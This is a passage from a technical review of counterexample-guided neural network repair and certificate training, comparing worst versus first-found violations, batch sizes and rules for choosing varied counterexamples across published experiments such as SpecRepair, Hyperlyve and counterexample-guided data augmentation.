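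The two papers also limited the loop differently. SpecRepair, as Bauer-Marquart and colleagues describe it, has a fixed limit on rounds, so anything that saves rounds will also raise the success rate. In their comparison of verifiers, Boetius and colleagues limited only time, which favours quick searches.

A third difference is what "stopping early" means. An optimiser that moves downhill in small steps may find only a tiny violation when it first crosses zero. ERAN's early-exit mode doesn't approach zero in this way, so the violation at its first counterexample may already be fairly large. The two papers may therefore have compared the worst violation with quite different alternatives.

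On this reading, large violations are worth using when they can be found quickly. BIM's results on MNIST fit that well but don't prove it, because BIM was faster than the verifier and also found larger violations, so speed alone might explain its success. A cleaner test would run BIM as usual and compare training on the smallest violation it finds with training on the largest. Neither paper reports such a test.

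### Two repairs of the same network

The most striking difference in the 2023 results concerns a single ACAS Xu network, $N_{2,7}$. The optimal verifier ran out of time on it. Both other methods produced a network that provably satisfies property 2:

| Search tool | Advice unchanged | Average change in scores |
|---|---|---|
| Early-exit verifier | 99.5% | 0.17 |
| SpecAttack, then early-exit verifier | 14.5% | 0.16 |

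Both repairs met the formal standard, but one is useless in practice because it changes the advice on more than four fifths of the inputs that the specification was never meant to affect. The average change in scores does not reflect this damage, as it is slightly smaller for the damaged network.

Boetius and colleagues ran each ACAS Xu repair only once, so a single bad training run could have caused this. But the earlier repair by Bauer-Marquart and colleagues, which kept only 14.5% of the advice, used the same network and the same kind of search. Their average change in scores was 0.15 instead of 0.16, so this was apparently a separate run. Two matching failures suggest that something about these counterexamples, or the order in which they arrive, makes the retraining go wrong.

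The result on $N_{2,7}$ can't be attributed to the size of the violations, because SpecAttack doesn't guarantee the worst violation and its accuracy on the other 33 networks was within 0.3 percentage points of the early-exit verifier's. The result does show that the choice of counterexamples can occasionally make a very large difference to a repair's side effects, even though the medians barely differ. Anyone repairing a network should check its other behaviour after every repair, and could try a different search tool if the result is bad.

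### Small networks and later work

All of these networks are small. The largest, for MNIST, has about 65,000 parameters, and Boetius and colleagues call it tiny next to the best image classifiers of the time. They also say that guaranteeing stable answers around 25 images has no practical relevance and that they chose this size so they could run 50 repairs per method.

The timings also depend on one verifier, in a 2022 version. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues had remarked that ERAN was built to confirm quickly that a property holds, not to generate counterexamples. A tool that finds first violations faster would increase the early-exit mode's lead, while one that completes full proofs faster would reduce it and might have kept the six ACAS Xu repairs from timing out. The round counts should depend less on the verifier's speed, although a different early-exit verifier would return different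 first violations.

No one seems to have repeated the controlled comparison in 2025 or 2026 on larger networks or with newer verifiers. Some researchers who train Lyapunov functions have instead adopted the third option, a quick search for large violations followed by a separate proof. Hu, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, search for the states that violate the training conditions most and say that this makes training more efficient. Their search skips the most computationally intensive part of optimal verification, which is proving that no worse state exists. A solver then certifies the result.

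A large violation doesn't help much if the network starts out badly wrong. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) uses a gradient search like BIM to find counterexamples for a controller and its Lyapunov function. Without a good starting network, training could not easily eliminate the counterexamples, which accumulated until training failed. The paper therefore adds a first training stage that gives the Lyapunov function roughly the right shape, so that training on counterexamples only has to refine it. Repair usually starts from a network that already does most of its job well, which may be one reason even first-found violations were good enough in the 2023 experiments.

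## Adding several counterexamples in each round

In the experiments that compared worst and first-found violations, each search returned one counterexample per property. But after finding one violation, a search can often find more with little extra effort, and retraining can use them all at once. A round's batch is the set of counterexamples it adds to the training list.

### When a larger batch saves time

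Larger batches involve the same trade-off as worst violations, fewer rounds against longer ones. With $N$ rounds, each spending a time $S$ on searching and a time $R$ on retraining, the total time apart from the final proof is

$$T = N\,(S + R).$$

A larger batch should lower $N$, because each retraining fixes more. It also raises $S$, because the search continues after its first success, and $R$, because training has more points to process. With subscripts for the batch size, batches of $b$ beat single counterexamples if

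$$\frac{N_1}{N_b} > \frac{S_b + R_b}{S_1 + R_1}.$$

An engineer can measure the right-hand side in a single round, but the left-hand side is harder to predict because it depends on how much the violations overlap.

Suppose a network violates 25 properties in 25 unrelated places, and fixing one violation doesn't help fix the others. Retraining then takes at least 25 rounds if each round adds one counterexample, but may take only one round if it adds 25.

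The one-parameter model, with output $\theta - x$ for $x$ between 0 and 1, is the opposite case. All its violations have the same cause, which is that $\theta$ is too low, so only the largest $x$ in a batch has any effect on retraining. If the verifier picks $b$ violating inputs at random, the largest of them leaves on average $1/(b+1)$ of the gap between $\theta$ and 1. One counterexample halves the gap, and nine reduce it to a tenth. Say each round costs 20 seconds plus one second per counterexample, and the loop runs until the average gap is at most 0.01:

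| Counterexamples per round | Rounds | Seconds per round | Total seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 21 | 147 |
| 3 | 4 | 23 | 92 |
| 9 | 2 | 29 | 58 |
| 99 | 1 | 119 | 119 |

Some batching helps a lot here, but the benefit soon diminishes. Halving the number of rounds requires roughly squaring the batch size, while the work per round grows in proportion to the batch size.

Ten counterexamples found in one batch are usually less useful than ten found one at a time, with retraining after each. Each one found this way is an input that retraining on all the earlier ones failed to fix. The counterexamples in a batch are all found on the same network, so retraining on the first might have fixed the other nine as well. Rules for making a batch more varied are meant to avoid this redundancy.

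Real networks presumably fall somewhere between these two cases, and only experiments can show where. No one seems to have published an experiment on repair or stability proofs that varies only the batch size. Existing methods produce batches in different ways, and some come with timings, but most lack a control.

### One counterexample per property

A repair loop has to check every property anyway, so it can take one counterexample from each property that fails. The closest thing to a comparison of batch sizes is in the 2021 SpecRepair experiments, where Bauer-Marquart and colleagues repaired an MNIST digit classifier for 1, 10 or 25 images at a time, with one robustness property per image.

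| Images repaired together | Successful repairs | Median accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 of 100 | 96.0% |
| 10 | 10 of 10 | 93.1% |
| 25 | 3 of 4 | 93.5% |

The lower accuracy in the lower rows may be due to the longer specification rather than the larger batches. The number of properties grows with the number of images, so the repairs in those rows have to satisfy more properties. A network that must be stable around 25 images has less freedom than one that must be stable around a single image, however many counterexamples each round adds.

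The rows also produce different things, though each covers 100 images in total, presumably the same ones. The first row yields 100 networks, each repaired around one image. Someone who wants a single network that is stable around all 100 images can't get it by choosing one of these.

The one failure with 25 images shows very little. The later MNIST repairs by Boetius and colleagues also covered 25 images at a time. All of those using the early-exit verifier succeeded, and their median accuracy was higher than in any row of this table. The two studies differ in more than the batch, but repairing 25 properties together evidently doesn't have to fail or reduce accuracy much.

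A proper test would run two versions of the loop on the same 25 properties. In each round, one version would add a counterexample for every property that fails, and the other would add only one, for instance the one with the largest violation. Any difference in rounds, time or accuracy would then come from the number of counterexamples added per round.

### One counterexample per failing region

A verifier can also find a batch of counterexamples to a single property by dividing the input set into pieces and searching each piece separately. Yarbrough and colleagues do this in Hyperlyve, which searches each linear region of the Lyapunov network.

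The method for finding counterexamples in a region depends on the condition being checked. The network is linear on each region, so evaluating it at the corners is enough to check that it is positive, and any counterexample found this way is the worst in its region. The decrease condition takes more work because the system's motion varies within a region, although the network's slope is constant there. The tool first runs a quick local search from the centre of the region. If that finds nothing, it computes guaranteed bounds and splits the region until it has either a proof or a counterexample.

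Yarbrough and colleagues' search for violations of the decrease condition stops at the first one it finds in each region. Before retraining, they therefore run a local optimiser from each of these points to reach the worst violation nearby. This gives them large violations without a proof that no worse one exists. They keep all counterexamples from earlier rounds and add a new set of spread-out samples each time they train.

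They also timed the tool on candidate networks from early and late in training. The table covers three of their systems: an inverted pendulum with a neural controller, the Lorenz equations (a three-variable model of convection, with settings that make it stable), and a two-joint robot arm.

| Candidate network | Time to first counterexample | Time to check all regions | Failing regions found |
|---|---|---|---|
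| Pendulum, early | 2.0 s | 5.0 s | 7 |
| Pendulum, late | 1.9 s | 5.7 s | 2 |
| Lorenz, early | 2.4 s | 11.8 s | 221 |
| Lorenz, late | 2.7 s | 11.8 s | 1 |
| Robot arm, early | 2.4 s | 136.2 s | 545 |
| Robot arm, late | 13.2 s | 124.9 s | 1 |

On the early Lorenz candidate, the 220 counterexamples after the first added about 0.04 seconds each. On the robot arm, the 544 further counterexamples added about 0.25 seconds each. These times are short partly because the regions are independent, so a 64-core processor can check many of them at once.

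If retraining takes ten seconds, however, the full Lorenz batch has to cut the number of rounds by a factor of 1.8 to make up for the time it adds to each round, and the full robot-arm batch by a factor of almost 12. If retraining takes 1,000 seconds, the full robot-arm batch has to cut the number of rounds by only about 12%.

Late in training, the full search finds no additional counterexamples. For the late robot-arm candidate, the tool found the only counterexample in 13 seconds, then spent another 112 seconds confirming that there were no others. Checking all regions takes about as long as proving a valid function correct, which took 143 seconds for the robot arm and 11.7 seconds for Lorenz. Requiring a complete batch therefore adds nearly the time of a full proof to every round, as does requiring the worst violation.

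Stopping the search a fixed time after the first counterexample would take less time. If counterexamples turn up at a steady rate, ten extra seconds would yield about 40 for the early robot-arm candidate and waste only ten seconds on the late one. Yarbrough and colleagues describe an optional early exit in their tool, so this rule should be easy to add.

The timings also show a weakness in the formula $N(S+R)$, which assumes that every round takes the same time. For the robot arm, α,β-CROWN found a counterexample to the early candidate in 2.6 seconds but needed 3,160 seconds for the late one. With a verifier like that, spending two more minutes on an early batch would be worthwhile if it avoided one late round, which would save almost an hour. The last few rounds, when violations are rare, matter most, and it isn't obvious that hundreds of early counterexamples reduce the number of these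 late rounds.

Yarbrough and colleagues say that finding a counterexample in every failing region improves training, but they do not run their loop with only one counterexample per round. Their complete runs took 43 seconds on average for Lorenz and 3,194 seconds for the robot arm. If each search took about as long as the ones in the table, there was time for at most three rounds on Lorenz and 25 on the robot arm. These are few rounds, but nobody knows how many there would have been with smaller batches.

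Their comparison with other tools doesn't isolate the effect of the batch either, because the programs differ in their networks, training procedures and verifiers. Fossil, an earlier program for learning and verifying Lyapunov functions, hit the one-hour limit on Lorenz, but on a three-variable epidemic model it took 2.6 seconds and Hyperlyve took 7.

The number of counterexamples in a batch depends on how finely the network divides the state space. The final pendulum network has 37 regions, while the final Lorenz network has 10,868. The same area of bad behaviour could produce one counterexample in a coarse network and a hundred in a fine one, so the 221 failing regions may reflect only a few distinct problems.

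### Regions built from samples

*Certifying Lyapunov Stability of Black-Box Nonlinear Systems via Counterexample Guided Synthesis* also takes counterexamples from every failing region, but it builds the regions by joining sampled states into triangles, or their equivalents in higher dimensions. It checks all of these in parallel. The method applies to systems whose equations are unknown and which researchers can only observe at chosen states. It uses a limit on how fast the system's motion can change from one state to the next to prove properties of a whole triangle from the samples at its corners.

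A check can fail either because the candidate function violates a condition or because the triangle is too large to verify from its corners. In both cases, the method observes the system at the suspicious state and adds the result to the samples. If the candidate satisfies the conditions there, the new sample divides the triangle into smaller ones, on which a proof may succeed. Many of the points in a batch therefore help with verification rather than learning.

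In one two-dimensional test, the loop succeeded with its sixth candidate after collecting 116,843 samples in 25 minutes. In another, it succeeded with its seventh after collecting 1,183 samples in 23 seconds. The two tests took nearly the same number of candidates, although the first used about a hundred times as many samples.

The candidates are quadratic functions with only three adjustable parameters in two dimensions and six in three. This leaves little to learn, so the small number of candidates should not be credited to the batches. The proof that the loop terminates also needs only one genuine counterexample per round.

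Extra counterexamples can slow the calculation in this setting, but unlike in network repair, they can't make the learner fail on a solvable problem. Each genuine counterexample rules out a set of bad parameters, and the learner either finds a point that satisfies every remaining constraint exactly or reports that none exists. Training a network with penalties can fail on a solvable problem because gradient descent may get stuck on a long list of constraints even when some setting of the parameters satisfies them all.

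The researchers also save time by storing the result for each triangle that passes and reusing it if the triangle stays the same. That works only if the candidate doesn't change. Retraining a network changes the function almost everywhere, so a repair loop would have to check every region again.

### Noisy copies of one counterexample

The way to enlarge a batch with the least computation is to search for one counterexample and generate the rest from it. *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) makes 20 copies of each counterexample, adds a little random noise to each copy, and trains on the copies as well. The systems it studies are lines of vehicles, formations of drones, and small power grids. The goal is string stability, which means that a disturbance does not grow as it passes from one member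 of the system to the next. For example, when the first car in a line brakes briefly, the cars behind it should not have to brake harder and harder.

The copies are added because a network may learn to satisfy the condition at one point while still violating it right beside that point. The verifier would then return a neighbouring point, and the loop would waste a round on essentially the same violation. Training on the copies should make the network satisfy the condition throughout the neighbourhood.

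Copying a counterexample leaves $S$ unchanged in the cost formula and barely affects $R$. Zhou and colleagues start with 30,000 samples and train on 24,000 of them, so one counterexample and its 20 copies add less than 0.1% to the training set.

The copies increase how often the network is trained on the violation. Training processes 32 samples per step, so one pass through the data takes about 750 steps. A single counterexample affects one of those steps, while 21 nearby points can affect up to 21. Part of any benefit may therefore come from this extra weight on the violation rather than from the noise.

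The loop needed two rounds for the vehicles, three for the drones and six for the power grid. These are low numbers, but Zhou and colleagues report no runs without copies for comparison. Useful controls would be runs with a single unmodified counterexample and runs with 21 identical ones. The runs with identical copies would show whether the noise helps beyond the extra weight the copies give the counterexample.

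Their timings suggest that searching for several real counterexamples might also have been practical, at least for the vehicles. With ten vehicles, retraining took 1,633 seconds and verification took 138. Even if the search had tripled the verification time, the total would have risen by only about 16%. For the drones, retraining took 411 seconds and verification took 785, so a longer search would have increased the total time much more.

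Copies all lie close to a violation that the search has already found, so they cannot reveal a separate one elsewhere, as a genuine counterexample can. They cover a neighbourhood well only when the network has few input variables. Twenty points can surround a state with two or three variables, but around a 784-pixel image they cover at most 20 of the 784 independent directions.

In network repair, a copy can also fall outside the property's input set. For ACAS Xu, a copy might place the intruder slightly nearer than property 2 covers. Training on it would force the network to obey the property where it does not apply, and might change good advice. Moving any such copy back to the edge of the input set before training avoids this.

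### Pools filled by many gradient searches

Falsifiers make it easy to collect large batches, because a graphics processor can run thousands of gradient searches at once from random starting points. The second stage of training in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* works this way. Each round starts from many random states, moves them towards larger violations, adds the results to a pool, and trains the controller and Lyapunov function on the pool. The loop stops when the pool has contained no violations for a set number of rounds.

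If the pool keeps every point, each round is slower than the last. When every round adds 1,000 points, the fiftieth trains on 50,000. With one pass through the pool per round, the total over all 50 rounds is 1,275,000 points. Limiting the pool to 5,000 points reduces that total to 240,000, less than a fifth as many.

The researchers do set such a limit. After each round, they sort the pool by violation size and keep only the counterexamples with the largest violations. A counterexample that the network now handles correctly has no violation left, so it is among the first removed when the pool is full. This keeps training focused on the remaining violations, but it removes the constraint that held the earlier fix in place. If later training undoes the fix, a new search has to find the violation again. With the limit, a loop with a training margin is also no longer guaranteed to end, because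 that guarantee requires every retraining to satisfy all the counterexamples found so far.

The pool can fail even with the limit. The researchers tested parts of their method separately on a cart that balances a pole and on a drone that moves in a vertical plane. The table shows the cart's success rates under three checks, from strictest to weakest.

| Training | Formal proof | Gradient search finds no violation | Simulated paths settle |
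|---|---|---|---|
| Counterexample stage alone | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| First stage with random samples, then counterexample stage | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| First stage alone | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Both stages, full method | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The drone results show the same pattern, except that the full method has no formal result for the drone. The first stage normally trains on states both inside and outside the region from which the system currently settles. Random samples do not provide this mixture. For the cart, the final region fills less than 1% of the training domain, so nearly all random samples fall outside it.

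The results fit the researchers' explanation that counterexamples pile up when the starting network is poor, but don't establish it. They are success rates and don't show how the pool of counterexamples changed, and the researchers did not vary the pool's size. A smaller pool might have failed just as badly, since the network would still have started with the wrong overall shape. The table does show that adding thousands of counterexamples did not make up for a poor starting network. Li and colleagues report the same difficulty more generally, saying that training on counterexamples typically needs a specially designed starting network.

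More searching doesn't reliably empty the pool of counterexamples either. For a drone with 12 state variables, longer gradient searches from more starting points often found new counterexamples even after prolonged training. Whether the pool is empty may therefore depend as much on how thorough the search was as on the network.

### Training on boxes instead of points

Even a large batch of points leaves gaps between them. Li and colleagues close these gaps by dividing the whole input set into boxes and training on the boxes instead. They use the verifier to compute a guaranteed lower bound on the required quantity over each box. The loss is the average amount by which these bounds fall below zero. If training can't raise the bound on some box above zero, they split that box and train on the pieces.

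The training set thus grows only where the network is hard to fix or the bounds are too loose. It also covers every input from the start, so training no longer depends on a search to find violations. Li and colleagues still add a loss for individual counterexamples as a safeguard, and the smaller boxes make these easier to find. The extra computation adds to $R$, because computing a guaranteed bound over a box takes more work than evaluating the network at a point.

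## Choosing counterexamples spread across the input space

A large batch of counterexamples saves little if they all call for the same correction. That is likely when a search keeps only the largest violations, because these tend to lie next to one another. Suppose a search over the inputs from 0 to 1 returns five counterexamples:

| Input | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
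| Violation size | 5 | 4.8 | 4.5 | 2 | 1 |

The three largest violations are at inputs 0.10, 0.12 and 0.15. Retraining on them corrects the same region three times and may not help with inputs near 0.60 and 0.90.

Large violations cluster like this because a network's output usually changes gradually between nearby inputs. In the example, the violation size falls by 10 per unit of distance from the worst point. If it keeps falling at that rate, every input between 0 and 0.4 has a violation larger than 2. A search of 10,000 evenly spaced inputs would find about 4,000 counterexamples there, all ranked above the one at 0.60.

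*Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning* (2025) cites Chan and colleagues' observation that failure-causing inputs often lie close together, and that similar failures may stem from one defect. In *RADIUM*, Dawson, Parashar and Fan (2024) warn that searching for the most severe failures produces less varied examples. Retraining then overfits to the over-represented cases, making the system less robust.

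### Rules for a more varied batch

The simplest remedy is to require a minimum distance between counterexamples. The user goes through them from the largest violation to the smallest and skips any that is too close to one already in the batch. In the example, a minimum distance of 0.2 selects 0.10, 0.60 and 0.90. A distance of 0.03 selects 0.10, 0.15, 0.60 and 0.90, which still includes the neighbours 0.10 and 0.15. A distance of 0.4 selects only 0.10 and 0.60. A good threshold therefore depends on how far apart the violations are, which the user may not know in advance.

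Farthest-point selection needs no threshold. It starts with the worst violation and repeatedly adds the counterexample that is farthest from its nearest neighbour in the batch. After 0.10 it adds 0.90, which is 0.8 away. It then adds 0.60, which is 0.3 from its nearest neighbour in the batch, while 0.15 is only 0.05 away. The drawback is that violation size doesn't affect any pick after the first, so a batch of two would contain the smallest violation in the list and omit one twice as large.

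Both rules depend on how the user measures distance. In ACAS Xu, the range to the intruder runs to tens of thousands of feet while its angle is in radians, so an unscaled distance would depend almost entirely on the range. Putting all the inputs on the same scale solves this. Distance between images is harder to measure, because shifting a picture by one pixel can change thousands of values without making it look any different.

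A tester can spread out the search itself by using a low-discrepancy sequence, a fixed list of points that fills a space more evenly than random points do. The best-known is the Halton sequence. For a single input, its points come from writing 1, 2, 3 and so on in binary and mirroring the digits behind the binary point. This gives 1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8, 5/8, 3/8, 7/8, with each new point landing in one of the widest remaining gaps. A second input uses base 3, a third base 5, and so on through the primes. The tester runs the network at these points and keeps the ones that violate the specification, whatever the size of the violation.

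Distance between inputs is only a rough guide to whether two counterexamples require different changes to the network. In the one-parameter model with output $\theta - x$, the inputs 0.2 and 0.9 are far apart, but both require a higher $\theta$. The gradient of the loss at a counterexample is more informative because it measures how the loss there responds to a change in each parameter. Its direction indicates which parameters need to change, and its length indicates how strongly the loss depends on them.

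*Deep Batch Active Learning by Diverse, Uncertain Gradient Lower Bounds* (Ash, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) describes BADGE, a method for active learning, where an algorithm chooses which unlabelled examples people should label. BADGE first computes a gradient for every candidate with respect to the parameters of the network's last layer, treating the network's own prediction as correct because the true label is still unknown. It then picks one candidate at random and adds others one by one, with probability proportional to the squared distance between a candidate's gradient and the nearest gradient already in the batch. Short gradients all lie close to zero and hence to one another, so this rule favours long gradients that point in different directions.

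Suppose the first three counterexamples in the example require changes to one parameter and the last two require changes to another, each in proportion to its violation size. Their gradients are (5, 0), (4.8, 0), (4.5, 0), (0, 2) and (0, 1). If the batch starts with the first, the squared distances of the others from it are 0.04, 0.25, 29 and 26. The next pick is 0.60 with probability 52%, 0.90 with probability 47%, and one of the first one's two neighbours with probability about 0.5%. Unlike farthest-point selection on the inputs, this rule is slightly more likely to pick the larger of the two distant violations.

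BADGE would need two changes to work for repair. It computes each gradient as if the network's prediction were correct. When the network is confidently wrong, that gradient is very short, so BADGE would tend to pass over some of the worst counterexamples. In repair the requirement is known, so engineers can use the gradient of the actual violation instead. They also need a loss whose gradient gets longer as the violation grows. A penalty equal to the violation size doesn't guarantee this, but a squared penalty does, because its gradient includes the violation size as a factor.

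No one seems to have tested this rule in a repair loop. Ash and colleagues tried 33 combinations of dataset, network type and batch size in their 2019 labelling experiments, and BADGE generally matched or beat the alternatives. Farthest-point selection, which measured distance using the network's internal description of each input, was often worse than random choice on complex data unless the network was convolutional (a type designed for images). Spreading points out helps only if the measure of distance is meaningful. They also often found that choosing varied points helped more early in training, while choosing points the network was uncertain about helped more later.

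Dawson and colleagues get variety by limiting the influence of severity. They draw failures at random, with a probability that depends on how likely the conditions are and how bad the outcome is. Once an outcome counts as a failure, making it worse can raise its probability of being drawn by a factor of at most 2.7. They report more varied failures and better controllers than with direct optimisation. But they also sample the repaired controllers instead of optimising them, so the variety of failures may not be the only reason the controllers are better.

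A set of counterexamples can be varied and still contain large violations. Yarbrough and colleagues find such sets by searching region by region, and their search produced 15 counterexamples across the domain during one training run for the pendulum. A retraining loop could also surround each of these counterexamples with noisy copies, as Zhou and colleagues do.

### The 2018 car-detector experiment

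In *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation*, Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) made an early direct comparison of several such rules. Their network, squeezeDet, draws boxes around cars in pictures of roads. They wrote a program that pastes one to three cars onto a background and adjusts the brightness, sharpness, contrast and colour. Since the program places the cars, the correct boxes are already known. Fourteen numbers describe each picture, and the search for counterexamples runs over these numbers instead of pixels.

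Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that match a real car, and recall is the share of real cars that it finds. A picture counted as a counterexample if either was below 75%. After training on 1,500 random pictures, the detector had precision and recall over 98% on ordinary test pictures.

Dreossi and colleagues then collected 1,500 counterexamples with each of four search methods. They added half of each set to the training data and kept the other half for testing. The first method picked pictures uniformly at random, and the second followed the Halton sequence. The third, cross-entropy sampling, used earlier results to steer the search towards failures. The fourth sampled at random but required its counterexamples to be at least 0.5 apart. For comparison, the team also tried ordinary augmentation by cropping, flipping and blurring half of the original pictures.

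They tested each retrained detector on held-out counterexamples from each of the four methods and on a mixture of them. The table shows the average gains over the original detector, in percentage points.

| Added training data | Precision gain | Recall gain | Seconds per counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary augmentation | 4.9 | 4.5 | – |
| Uniform sampling | 14.4 | 14.6 | 30 |
| Halton sequence | 16.1 | 14.6 | 92 |
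| Cross-entropy sampling | 16.1 | 6.2 | not given |
| Uniform with minimum distance | 15.0 | 14.3 | 55 |

The recall gain listed for Halton is probably a mistake. Dreossi and colleagues also give the scores on each test set, and for Halton these average to a gain of 13.3 points. The same calculation reproduces all the other gains in the table.

Counterexamples clearly helped more than ordinary augmentation. The experiment doesn't show how much of the advantage came from using failures, because ordinary augmentation only altered old pictures, while the other methods added new ones. Adding 750 new pictures that the detector already handled correctly would have separated the two effects.

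### Did variety cause the gain?

Dreossi and colleagues' results give little support to their claim that the Halton sequence did best overall because its samples were more diverse. Halton leads uniform sampling by 1.6 points in precision but, with the corrected figure, trails it by 1.3 points in recall. On the mixed test set, it leads by 2.8 points in precision and 0.1 in recall. On the hardest test set, the one from cross-entropy sampling, the detector trained on Halton counterexamples had the lowest precision and recall of the four. The figures are averages over five experiments, and the paper does not indicate how much the results varied.

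Dreossi and colleagues also don't measure how varied each set was, and their Halton points seem not to have been evenly spread. In 10,000 samples, uniform sampling found 103 counterexamples and Halton found 287. A sequence that covers the space evenly should find about as many as uniform sampling, because both sample each region in proportion to its size. Perhaps the Halton points fell unusually often where the detector does badly. Halton also took three times as long per counterexample, which is hard to reconcile with its higher count.

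The minimum-distance rule changed the gains by only about half a point, but it was a very weak test of variety. The distance between two pictures goes up by 1 for each difference in background or car model, so any such difference exceeds the minimum of 0.5. With 35 backgrounds and 36 car models, two random pictures rarely have the same background and car models. The rule therefore rejected very few pictures, and sampling with it produced 96 counterexamples per 10,000 samples, almost as many as uniform sampling. A minimum distance of 2 or 3 would have been a more informative test.

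The best evidence for variety is that cross-entropy sampling raised recall less than half as much as the other three methods did. Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues (2019), whose *VERIFAI* toolkit took over the 2018 method, report that samplers that use feedback from earlier results are good at generating similar counterexamples. The 2018 results therefore suggest that tightly clustered counterexamples do harm, but not that evenly spread ones are better than random ones.

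Random counterexamples were also the fastest to find. At the reported speeds, finding 1,500 takes 12.5 hours with uniform sampling, 23 with the distance rule and 38 with Halton. Uniform sampling could have found about 4,600 in the time Halton needed for 1,500, but Dreossi and colleagues did not compare the methods given equal time.

### Repeated rounds and mixing ratios

Dreossi and colleagues also ran their loop for three rounds, using only uniform sampling. In each round they tried adding four amounts of counterexamples: 8%, 17%, 35% and 50% of the original training set, or about 120, 255, 525 and 750 pictures in the first round. They used the best detector from each round to find counterexamples for the next. The table gives precision and recall on the newest held-out counterexamples.

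| Round | 8% added | 17% added | 35% added | 50% added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.3 / 87.1 | 82.0 / 92.2 | 82.3 / 91.1 | 80.0 / 91.5 |
| 2 | 71.6 / 86.1 | 72.9 / 86.3 | 75.7 / 87.6 | 82.2 / 91.9 |
| 3 | 75.8 / 88.6 | 87.9 / 94.7 | 77.0 / 84.8 | 79.0 / 91.7 |

No ratio was best in every round. In the second round, more counterexamples gave better results, but in the third, a ratio of 17% did much better than 35% or 50%. On ordinary pictures, precision and recall stayed above 98% at every ratio, and some detectors exceeded 99.5% on both.

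Later rounds partly undid earlier fixes, even though the first-round training pictures stayed in the training set. The best second-round detector had a precision of 86.5% on the held-out counterexamples from the first round, but no third-round detector exceeded 84%.

Collecting the counterexamples took about 6 hours in the first round, 14 in the second and 26 in the third. Dreossi and colleagues stopped the fourth search after more than 50 hours. They treat this growing difficulty as an informal sign that the detector was becoming more reliable.

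### Error tables

The same study tested an approach that narrows the search instead of spreading it out. The approach uses an error table, which has one row per counterexample and columns for features such as car model, background, brightness and position. For features without a natural order, such as car model, Dreossi and colleagues look for the most common values or combinations. In one set of 500 counterexamples, 13 showed a forest road with a white car driving away from the camera and other cars facing it.

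For numerical features, they use principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the counterexamples vary most. They interpret the result inconsistently. They first say that a feature with a large weight in this direction hardly matters, because the detector fails whatever the feature's value. They then take the large weights for car position and brightness as signs that the detector is sensitive to these features. The first interpretation seems more natural, since a large weight means that failures occur over a wide range of values.

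The tables still made the search more productive. The most frequent car models among the failures were a white Porsche, a yellow Corvette and a light green Fiat. The most frequent backgrounds were a narrow forest bridge, an indoor car park and a city centre. When Dreossi and colleagues limited the search to the parts of the space the table pointed to, they found 329 counterexamples in 10,000 samples, compared with 103 for uniform sampling.

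Retraining on 250 of these pictures gave a precision of 76.6% and a recall of 88.1% on the mixed test set, compared with 77.0% and 88.2% for 750 uniformly sampled counterexamples. The error table may not be the reason that a third as many pictures did nearly as well, because in the first round of the repeated loop, about 255 uniformly sampled counterexamples did slightly better than 750. Any 250 counterexamples might have been enough, and the study has no direct comparison with 250 random ones on the same test sets. It does show that narrowing the search needn't hurt, provided the search still covers several causes of failure.

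### Comparisons from 2026

Newer experiments also suggest that avoiding a very narrow set of counterexamples matters more than spreading them as widely as possible. In *FuzzInsight*, Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner (2026) generated failures by altering test images with fog, blur, brightness changes and similar effects. They compared three rules for choosing which image to alter next. TensorFuzz keeps returning to a few images, DeepHunter chooses by probability, and their own rule, Equalized Sampling, limits repetition. After retraining, they measured accuracy on held-out altered images. The differences were largest on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes.

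| Rule | Share of original images that produced failures (all datasets) | Accuracy gain on held-out failures (CIFAR-100) |
|---|---|---|
| TensorFuzz | 7% | 24.0 points |
| DeepHunter | 65% | 77.4 points |
| Equalized Sampling | 78% | 84.1 points |

Going from 7% to 65% of the images made a large difference, but going from 65% to 78% added less than seven points. DeepHunter and Equalized Sampling were almost equal on handwritten digits and traffic signs, and DeepHunter was slightly ahead on photographed house numbers. TensorFuzz also reduced accuracy on ordinary images by 21 points on average, and by 43 on CIFAR-100. Vekariya and colleagues apparently retrained on the altered images alone, and including the original images might have reduced this loss.

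They also tried seven measures of which internal behaviours of the network the search had already covered. The choice of measure hardly affected the retraining results, so the variety of the original images seems to be what mattered.

*Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared random choice with 14 other selection rules on images, text and Android apps. Each rule selected 50 to 200 inputs for retraining. Random choice raised accuracy by an average of 4.04 points over 30 settings. Geometric diversity, a rule for choosing inputs whose features differ as much as possible, raised it by 4.18. Another diversity rule, based on the standard deviation of the features, raised it by 3.24. Its gain grew from 0.89 points with the smallest batches to 4.76 with the largest, perhaps because a few extreme inputs represent the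 whole set poorly.

These rules choose inputs before anyone knows whether the network gets them wrong, so their batches also contain inputs that it already handles correctly. A rule called DSA, which looks for inputs that the network processes unlike its training data, found the most failures, averaging about 105 among the 125 inputs it chose. Retraining on these inputs still lowered accuracy by an average of 0.28 points over the 22 classification settings.

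DSA's failures also fell into more separate clusters than those of any other rule, so lack of variety doesn't easily explain the loss of accuracy. Most of the loss came from two malware datasets, where accuracy fell by 23 and 28 points. In the other 20 settings, DSA raised accuracy by about 2.3 points on average. For malware, Zhang and colleagues recommend retraining on the chosen inputs alone, so the network was probably retrained on almost nothing but failures. Even a varied batch of counterexamples may need to be mixed with ordinary data.

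*Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (Clement, Pierro and colleagues, 2026) spreads out the search for counterexamples. A safety certificate is a function that marks a set of states from which a system stays safe. The method samples states, labels each as violating or not, and trains many small decision trees on the labels. The trees divide the state space into boxes. Together, the boxes that the trees consistently classify as violating cover a chosen share of the violating volume, such as 95%, with high confidence. The method draws new states evenly from these boxes, checks each one exactly, and trains on the real violations. A verifier still provides the final proof.

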